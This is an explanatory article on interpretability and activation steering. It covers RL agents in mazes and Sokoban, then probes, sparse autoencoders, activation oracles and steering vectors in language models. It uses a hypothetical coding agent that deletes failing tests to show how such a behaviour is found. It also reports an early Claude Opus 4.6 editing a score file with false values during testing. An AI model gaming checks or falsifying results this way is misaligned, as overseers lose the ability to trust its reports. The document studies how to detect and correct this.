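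A four-legged robot that could not sense its surroundings also improved when a person steered it through its units. Its average distance among obstacles rose from 6.55 to 16.94. A robot with vision that was trained for that course averaged 18.64. Some participants found the legged robot harder to control than the car. The stop command was safe on flat ground but could make the robot roll forward on a downhill slope.

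Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to giving users control. Users can easily undo a change, because a behaviour stops after a set time or when they press another key, and one key returns the agent to its default behaviour. But the changes are temporary, so the car doesn't learn to brake for traffic cones and a person has to keep watching for them. Li and colleagues also note that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

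### Changing where a maze solver goes

Policy Dissection looks for one unit per movement. In 2023, Mini and colleagues found that many parts of a maze-solving network tracked its goal. The agent was trained to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

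The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right in 71.4% of them, while a simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right in 82.4%. One of these, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after the model accounted for the number of steps along the path. Only the steps should matter to an agent that plays perfectly, so this agent seems to be drawn to cheese that looks close.

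A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. The researchers found by inspection that 11 of them had high activations at the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by activation resampling, which replaces some of the activations for one input with those the network computes for another. If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, taking their activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour. Taking them from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved.

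In 200 mazes, resampling the channels from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Even a perfect result would have been below 100%, because a new cheese position often requires the same first move. The 11% would have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must also carry other information.

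A stricter control gave weaker results. Across all squares of 30 mazes, resampling the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. As expected, the position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese channels, but the difference was small. Averaging over every square may hide a few decisive changes, because most squares in a maze offer no real choice.

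The researchers then moved the goal by hand. They set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 in the layer alone. The agent often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the shortest path to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right actions along it,

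$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps, and $a_i$ is the right action in situation $s_i$. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the 11 channels. This gap is larger than it looks. On a ten-step path with exactly these values, the chance of walking straight to the target would be about 1.3% in the first case and 2.6% in the second, though the agent could still arrive after a few wrong moves. Actually moving the cheese worked better than either edit, and squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to target.

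The researchers also used steering vectors. To make a "cheese vector", they recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, then subtracted the activations for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares. Adding the vector did not have the opposite effect, probably because the network has already detected the cheese, so a stronger signal for the same object in the same place adds no new information.

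A second vector came from comparing the original maze with a version that had an open path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

The cheese vector avoids the problem that Poupart and colleagues found at a fork, where the activations are the same whichever route the agent is about to take. The two recordings used to compute it differ because one image contains cheese and the other doesn't, so the vector may capture the sight of the cheese rather than a tendency to pursue it. In most of the mazes the researchers examined, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

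People have disagreed about whether channel 55 is part of the agent's motivation or just marks where the cheese is. One reply is that motivation in a network must consist of simple operations like this one, and that "wanting cheese" is just having a circuit that draws the agent to a marked place. The distinction still matters for changing behaviour, because moving the marker redirects an agent that already goes to marked places. It can't make the parcel robot treat flowers as something to avoid if no part of its network connects flowers with avoidance.

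### Changing a plan before the agent acts

An agent's plan is another place to intervene. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban agent with a memory, whose network runs its three layers three times before each move. The agent has no built-in planning procedure.

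The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read one property from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. Together, the predictions formed a map of the agent's intended route. The map became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait a few steps before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports similar results from work done at the same time.

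A probe of this kind has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "up" or "never". To change the plan at square $(x, y)$, the researchers added that vector to the activations there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route at every step, and added the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had made that move. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so the measure reflected the agent's competence as well as its change of route. For comparison, they repeated the tests with vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

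| Layer changed | Agent rerouted | With untrained probes | Box rerouted | With untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Meaningless vectors sent the agent the long way in roughly three levels out of ten, though this varied widely from one set of vectors to the next. The trained vectors did better in every case. Disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it, so a success rate for steering means little without this kind of comparison.

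These vectors represent what the agent will do, unlike the cheese vector, which represents something it sees. After an intervention, Bush and colleagues read the plan again and found that it followed the new route. They also tried using the method to push the agent towards the correct solution on levels it normally fails, and report that its behaviour again responded to the altered plan as expected.

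In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then showed that probes weren't necessary for an agent of the same design. They went through all 96 channels and labelled 59 "path channels". In these channels, a high activation at a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Some hold moves for the next few steps, and others, the long-term channels, hold later moves. When two boxes will pass through the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is over.

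To check the labels, the researchers changed the channels in 10,000 situations and counted how often this made the agent switch to a move they had chosen. Changing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute the lower success rate of the agent-movement channels to their mattering only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Changing the channels that hold just the next action worked almost every time, but that amounts to choosing the move directly.

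They also worked out how the network builds a plan. Certain weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase it, which lets another path take over. If two paths for a box compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

This explanation led to an edit that gave the agent a new ability. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, longer paths became stable, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. This is only one level, so it shows what an edit can do but not how reliably it works. Still, it partly answers the question that the CoinRun researchers had left open.

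### Redundancy and partial control

In both CoinRun and the maze, the researchers could compare an edit to the network with a change to the game. Making the buzzsaws invisible harmed the agent's play far more than the buzzsaw edit did, and moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than changing the 11 channels. The networks therefore also held the same information in places the researchers had not found. Training rewards good play and does not discourage a network from storing a fact several times.

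In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the agent's solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of those channels lowered it by 41.3%, but part of the agent's ability to plan survived in the other 22. Erasing the 37 channels that don't hold paths lowered it by 10.5%, so the path labels did not cleanly separate planning from everything else.

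Covering more of the copies makes an edit stronger, but it also affects more of the network's other functions. The CoinRun edits stopped at about 50% blindness for this reason. The side effects also make it important to measure specificity, which these studies did unevenly. The CoinRun experiment counted deaths by cause, which would reveal some kinds of unintended damage. The maze and Sokoban experiments mostly measured whether the agent took the intended route, and the driving experiment measured the performance of the agent and the person together.

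A network can use the same channels for several objects. In later work, researchers trained a smaller network on Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, before it reaches a gem. The same channels responded to all three keys, and their level of activation indicated which key the agent was after. Sparse autoencoders, which often separate mixed features, found the same shared pattern. The diversity hypothesis may explain this, since the layout of the levels varied during training but the order of the keys did not.

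This network was nevertheless easy to redirect. In a test maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one late layer made it choose the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. In an earlier layer, adding 0.3 sent it to the red key in 75% of runs. Steering vectors like those used in the cheese maze worked much less well here.

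The researchers could not predict which number would lead to which key, so they had to try a range. They think the additions work by imitating a later stage of the game, because the network's activations become less negative as the agent collects keys. Setting the activations to zero around three of the maze's four objects was more precise, and the agent then always went to the fourth. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of any chosen region. These results come from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training.

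By August 2023, several members of the maze team had also changed the output of language models by adding vectors to their activations. These activations don't correspond to squares on a board, and there are far too many to inspect by eye.

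## How is a behaviour located inside a model with billions of parameters?

A language model keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, for every token it processes. Each layer reads this list and adds to its values. Most entries in the list have no single meaning, and neither do most individual neurons.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing parts of language models, attributes this to superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it stores each feature as a direction in activation space and lets the directions overlap slightly. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Suppose the directions for "Portuguese" and "test files" have a cosine of 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular.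 When "test files" is active at strength 5, a measurement along the "Portuguese" direction gives 0.5, even if the text contains no Portuguese. Such errors stay small as long as few features are active at once.

Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it responds to unrelated things, and switching it off affects all of them. Most of the useful directions in CoinRun happened to lie close to single channels, but in a large language model, researchers usually look for a direction that involves many neurons.

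### Probes for a known behaviour

Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Since the user already knows what to look for, the simplest way to locate this behaviour is with a linear probe.

1. Collect moments just before the agent deletes a test, and similar moments just before it repairs the code.
2. Record the activations $x$ at one layer in each case.
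3. Fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$ is close to 1 for the deletions and close to 0 for the repairs.
4. Check the probe on runs that played no part in the fitting, then repeat the procedure at other layers.

The first layer at which the probe works indicates where the information becomes easy to read, and $w$ is a candidate direction for an edit. Probes can also detect information that the model's text doesn't reveal. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which a linear probe predicted whether an answer was correct, while the model's written confidence was almost uninformative.

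A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. If the agent deletes tests mainly in Python projects, the probe may detect Python rather than deleted tests. The user can guard against this by including Python projects in both groups, but only for confusions they have thought of. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. Their work is also the clearest example of using probes on a network trained entirely by reinforcement learning.

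### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations, and people work out afterwards what the directions mean. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard form. The encoder turns the activations $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

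$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's strength. Training adjusts the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b_E$ and $b_D$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of the code, which favours codes with mostly zero entries. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

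In a small example, the activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "test files" in direction $(1, 0)$, "deletion" in direction $(0, 1)$ and "deleting test files" in direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, with offsets $b_E = (-5, -5, -0.2)$, and $b_D$ is zero. For $x = (3, 4)$, the calculation is as follows.

- Multiplying by the encoder gives $(3, 4, 5)$.
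- Adding the offsets gives $(-2, -1, 4.8)$, and ReLU turns this into the code $z = (0, 0, 4.8)$.
- The decoder returns $4.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84)$, which is close to the original.
- The squared error is $0.12^2 + 0.16^2 = 0.04$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.04 + 0.48 = 0.52$.

The code $(3, 4, 0)$ would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but its loss would be 0.7, so training favours the single specific feature. Real dictionaries are much larger. Wang and colleagues use dictionaries with about 16,000 features, of which roughly 50 to 820 are active on a given token, depending on the settings.

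SAEs can also find readable features in agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to sort shapes into four buckets. The agent learned first by supervised learning and then by reinforcement learning. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket accepts which shape, and the agent must infer the rule from rejected moves. One SAE feature was active when the agent opened a game by sending a circle to bucket 1, a guess that is right under only one of the rules and succeeded about half the time. Features selected for at least 80% precision each covered 89% of the decisions involving a given shape or bucket.

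This SAE was also trained to predict the agent's actions, so it is less surprising that it has features tied to actions. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether changing any of its features would make the agent play differently.

### From a user's phrase to a feature

After training, each feature is identified only by a number. A program names a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and prompting a language model to describe what they have in common. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the language model then uses its description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

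A user could then search the labels for "deletes failing tests". This works only if the dictionary contains such a feature and its label uses similar words. Otherwise, the nearest match might be "unit tests", which would be active whenever the agent reads or runs a test.

The user can avoid this reliance on wording by supplying examples. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, wanted to find features behind the philosophical vocabulary that small models use when someone asks about their inner lives. They sorted answers into group A, which used the vocabulary, group B, which answered the same questions without it, and group C, which answered practical questions such as how to change a tyre. They then scored each feature $i$ by

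$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{z}(\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_B)_i + \mathrm{z}(\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_C)_i\right],$$

where $\bar{a}$ is a feature's average activation in a group and $\mathrm{z}$ expresses a difference in standard deviations across all features. For the coding agent, A would hold deleted tests, B repaired programs and C unrelated work. Comparing A only with C would mostly find features for tests in general.

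With thousands of features to search, some will match any set of examples by chance. To guard against this, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method that gives each feature an artificial twin. The twins have the same correlations with each other as the real features, but no link to the property under study. A real feature counts only if it clearly outperforms its twin. Among the 512 most active features in one layer of a model with 70 million parameters, 129 passed the test for a link to the sentiment of film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false positives.

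Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't establish that. It limits false discoveries, not missed ones, and a feature for dates can be real but unrelated to sentiment.

### Whether a label predicts an effect

A feature's label describes when the feature is active. A user who wants to change a behaviour needs to know what happens when the feature is made stronger or weaker, and the label may not describe that. For example, a feature labelled "unit tests" may be active whenever tests are on the screen but have no influence on whether the agent deletes them.

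Wang and colleagues measured how useful interpretable features are for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they calculated an average interpretability score and steered the model with 100 of its features. Another language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one very low rating pulls the score down.

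The two scores were only weakly related. Kendall's rank coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54, and there was no sign of a positive relation in the two least sparse groups.

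They then looked for features that actually do something. They amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens,

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Using features that caused a large change, in either direction, raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smallest model and from 0.142 to 0.289 on the largest. These are still low scores on a scale that goes up to 2.

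After this selection, an SAE's interpretability no longer predicted how much its steering score had improved (coefficient −0.069). Wang and colleagues conclude that readable features may be irrelevant to good steering. But they measured improvement as a percentage, which favours SAEs with low starting scores. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start slightly higher, which would hide some of their advantage. The result is a good reason to test features directly, but it does not show that labels are useless once the inactive features are removed.

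Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a few features more closely, including one in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, labelled "AI self-disclaimer", which refers to statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They added the feature's direction to the residual stream at different strengths while the model answered questions about itself. At strength 500, the added vector is about a third as long as the average activation vector at that layer.

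| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature produced fewer disclaimers, although its label suggests it should produce more. At +500, the model wrote about being deep in contemplation instead. However, most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a basic check for varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

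In Gemma-2-2B, weakening a similar feature left the text fluent and reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, as the label would suggest, but every answer also switched to using "we". A planned check of the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other clean example. The evidence is good that a label can miss a side effect, but much weaker that features often do the opposite of what their labels suggest.

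The study also showed that testing features one at a time can miss what they do together. When the researchers suppressed three related features in Qwen at once, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless codes in place of content. Suppressing a single feature with about the same total disturbance did this in 1 of 90 answers, and random directions did so in 6 of 2,400. Suppressing five other sets of three features never did. The researchers think the remaining features normally compensate when one is missing, much as the CoinRun agent could still detect some buzzsaws after the edit. But seven answers is a small number, and four of them came from a single prompt, for a tomato soup recipe.

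Neither study used an agent that acts over many steps.

### What a dictionary leaves out

In the worked example, the activations contained plenty of "deletion", but that feature's entry in the code was zero because the narrower feature "deleting test files" was active instead. Researchers call this absorption. A user who weakened "deletion" whenever it was active would miss the deletion of test files, which was the case that mattered. In a related problem called splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Leask and colleagues which found no set of basic features that stays the same at every dictionary size. The features therefore depend partly on how the SAE was trained, and another dictionary may not have a "deletion" feature.

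Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that their top features in Qwen stayed stable when they repeatedly resampled the texts used for ranking. They kept the dictionary fixed, so they did not test whether the same features would emerge from a newly trained one.

Some concepts have no SAE feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) lists unpredictable gaps in coverage among the drawbacks of SAEs. The gaps may be worse for agents, because researchers often train an SAE on an early version of a model and apply it to the finished one. Two of the three SAEs in the steering-grid study came from models that had not yet gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If the coding agent learned its habit through reinforcement learning, an SAE from before that stage may have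 no feature for it. Training a new SAE for a very large model is expensive.

### Tracing a circuit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) covers one layer and doesn't show how the model gets from its input to its output. Circuit tracing links features across layers, one input at a time.

1. Researchers train a substitute for part of each layer. It works much like an SAE, but it predicts what that part of the layer will output instead of reconstructing what went in.
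2. They run the model on the chosen input and hold fixed its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. With these fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up.
3. They calculate every active feature's contribution to later features and to the next token. A feature with activation 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the feature it feeds into.
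4. They remove the weak links. What remains is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features involved and their influence on each other. It also includes error terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce.
5. They change a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 as it completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". By the end of that line, the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme for the next. Claude's training includes reinforcement learning, so circuit tracing works on models trained this way. But a couplet is a single short answer, and each graph explains one token. To study the deleted tests, someone would first have to find the token at which the agent commits to deleting them, which might be in a plan it wrote an hour earlier.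 The graphs also take skill to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that attribution graphs and SAEs "don't speak for themselves".

### Readouts in plain language

Several newer methods turn activations directly into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the program adds one recorded activation vector $v$ to the oracle's own activations $x$ at each placeholder:

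$$x' = x + \|x\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one it is added to. Training used about a million examples, including some in which the model had to predict the words around a passage from its activations alone. It took 10 hours of computing on a single H100 graphics chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion.

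Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep secrets. In one test, the model gives hints about a word but never uses it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Oracles can also describe what fine-tuning changed, given the difference between a model's activations before and after it. One detected that a model had learned to give risky financial advice, even though the prompt had nothing to do with money. A user could try the same comparison on an agent before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 but did not test any on an agent's long runs.

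An oracle can answer fluently even when the activations don't support the answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites a 2026 test of released oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too vague to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention deletion is therefore weak evidence that deletion is absent.

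Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer a partial answer with their natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes the activations in text and another reconstructs them from that text alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so a description that leaves out important information scores badly. The trained autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

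The team used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, when an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Finding these examples is more useful than a feature number to a user who wants the behaviour gone, because the developer can correct them.

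Editing the description can also steer the model. In the rabbit couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. However, the descriptions contain invented details. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore trust general themes, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens, more than specific details.

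*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach and finds one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same token $t$ and at later ones $t'$, averaged over a thousand texts:

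$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model write, now or later. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. This requires no training or labelling, and a user can look up the direction for a word such as "delete".

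To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the direction for the chosen item with the direction for another put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers then split ordinary concept vectors, made from the activations when someone asks about a concept, into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. Swapping the first part, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder worked in 5%. A small part of the activations can therefore control what the model reports.

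Other behaviour doesn't depend on that part. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes giving Claude a Spanish passage and swapping "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A coding agent that has deleted tests thousands of times in training may also do so automatically. Swapping lens directions might then change how it describes its plan but not whether it deletes the tests.

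The lens has picked up relevant words during an agent's work. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. Anthropic reads this as a sign of intent, but the word could also describe what the model was already doing, and the summary mentions no test of whether removing it would have stopped the edit. The lens also has direct access only to single-token concepts, so it may well have a direction for "delete" but not for "delete the test instead of fixing the bug". Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

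## How does steering through activations work, and when does it fail?

The simplest way to use a direction for a behaviour is to add it to the network's activations, or subtract it from them, while the network runs. When the user stops, the model behaves as it did before. The maze experiments used the cheese vector this way, and researchers have since applied the method to many language models. Steering often works on average, but on a particular input it can have no effect or do the opposite of what the user wanted.

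### Subtracting one average from another

The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA). It needs positive examples, which show the behaviour, and negative examples, which show its opposite or its absence. At one layer, the method changes the activations $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_+ - \bar{h}_-),$$

where $\bar{h}_+$ and $\bar{h}_-$ are the average activations for the two sets and $\alpha$ is the strength. If the averages are $(5, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$, the steering vector is $(3, 0)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it turns $(2, 4)$ into $(3.5, 4)$.

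In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made their examples from two-answer multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers gave the model this question twice, ending once with the letter for "yes" and once with the letter for "no", and recorded the activations at that letter. They then averaged the difference in activations over many such pairs. Subtracting cancels whatever the two versions share, and averaging cancels the effect of the letter itself if "A" and "B" stand for the behaviour about equally often.

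The steering experiments used two Llama 2 Chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, both trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The program added the steering vector to the model's activations at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert, the smaller model called it a great idea if twice the sycophancy vector was added, and recommended a balanced diet if the same amount was subtracted.

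The larger model gave an average probability of 0.57 to test answers that accept correction by people. Adding a vector for this behaviour raised the figure to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the figure to 0.45. A written instruction alone raised it to 0.79, and the instruction and vector together raised it to 0.93. For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector raised the probability and subtracting it lowered the probability. For sycophancy, adding the vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics chip.

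### Layer, strength and sign

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried all of them with strengths of 1 and −1. Layer 13 worked best in the smaller model, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The activations for a behaviour and its opposite begin to separate only about a third of the way through the network, so subtracting one from the other in earlier layers leaves little difference to steer with. Adding the layer-13 vector at about layer 17 or later had much less effect, perhaps because the model had already used the information by then.

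The best layer to steer depends on the model and the behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) takes its layers from earlier work on Qwen2.5-7B, which used layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination (making up facts). The researchers had no published values for the 14-billion-parameter version, so they chose layers at the same relative depth, replacing layer 20 of 28 with layer 34 of 48.

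The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the length of the vector and of the activations. Some researchers scale every vector to length 1, as in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the change. Even with vectors of length 1, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses a strength of 2,000 on a Gemma model and 200 on a Qwen model. A strength that works on one version of a model may not work on another. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a strength of 0.5 suited later versions of the Apertus model but made the earliest versions incoherent, so the researchers used 0.2 for those.

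A negative $\alpha$ steers away from the behaviour, though adding and subtracting the vector need not have equal and opposite effects. A user can also steer towards something incompatible with the unwanted behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that ready-made vectors for critical roles rivalled a CAA vector built specifically to reduce sycophancy. The researchers compared both kinds of vector with ten random ones at the same strength, for the same reason that Bush and colleagues tried untrained probes on the Sokoban agent.

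*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a weakness in CAA's formula, which adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. A model about to refuse gets the same push as one about to comply, so one setting of $\alpha$ can give uneven results.

### Character traits from a description

Writing hundreds of paired questions for every behaviour is slow. Anthropic's persona vectors (Chen et al., 2025) start from a plain-language description of a trait. The rest of the process is automatic and, like CAA, ends by taking the difference between two averages, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

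The contrast comes from opposed instructions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists sets of them for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. One instruction for evil has the model take satisfaction in human suffering, and its counterpart has it try to reduce suffering. For the coding agent that deletes failing tests, one instruction could describe an engineer who removes tests that get in the way, and the other an engineer who treats every failing test as a sign of a bug. The agent would then work on the same tasks under both instructions.

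According to the textbook, applying a vector with negative strength can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident, and developers can also use the vectors for monitoring. In preventative steering, developers instead add the vector during fine-tuning. This is meant to reduce how much training builds the trait into the weights, because the vector already supplies it.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried the method on 50 behaviours with Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five positive and five negative prompts and combined them with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the target behaviour.

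| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. As they increased the steering strength, the score for most behaviours rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant.

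Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If the steering average includes the highest strengths tested, it exaggerates the damage at moderate strengths. But steering's three-point advantage on personality traits is small compared with a coherence loss of about 39 points. The experiments also tested steering only at layer 15, and another layer might work better for public figures.

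### Why one vector helps on some inputs and backfires on others

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors from every type had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the intended one.

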